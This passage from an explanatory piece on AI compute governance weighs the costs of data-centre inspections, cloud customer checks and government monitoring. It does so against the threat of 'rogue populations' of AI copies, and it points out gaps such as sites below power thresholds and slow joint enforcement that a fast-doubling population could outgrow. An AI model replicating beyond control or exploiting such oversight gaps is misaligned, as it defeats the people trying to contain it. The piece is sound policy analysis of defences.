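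Inspections become more expensive as the power threshold for inspecting a data centre falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that lowering it from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would bring in 8 to 90 times as many data centres. If one inspection team could visit 100 sites a year, 100 teams would need one to three years to check 10,000 to 30,000 sites, and the fleet would have grown several-fold by then. The same teams could check only the sites above 10 megawatts in less than two months, but they would miss the building with 100,000 rogue copies.

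Monitoring compute also has a commercial cost. The case for leaving American clouds open to Chinese companies, as the Carnegie Endowment sets it out, is that the United States keeps its market share, some insight into what those companies are doing, and the option of restricting them later. A similar argument applies to checks on customers in general. If the checks are so burdensome that customers move to a cloud provider that doesn't require them, the authorities will see less than before.

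Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise secrets, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. Cloud providers would gain some of that power. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also competes with it, so a duty to examine large customers' work would give Google an official reason to study a rival. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities were already investigating such relationships, but they expect their proposal to have little effect on competition because it covers so few companies.

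Monitoring would also give governments more power. A government with a register of every large AI customer and the authority to switch off their chips could help stop a rogue population, but it could also use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large users and require several parties to approve any enforcement. Limiting checks protects most people's privacy but leaves small rogue populations undetected. Requiring joint approval makes abuse harder, but if the parties took four weeks to agree, a population that doubled every week would be 16 times as large when they acted.
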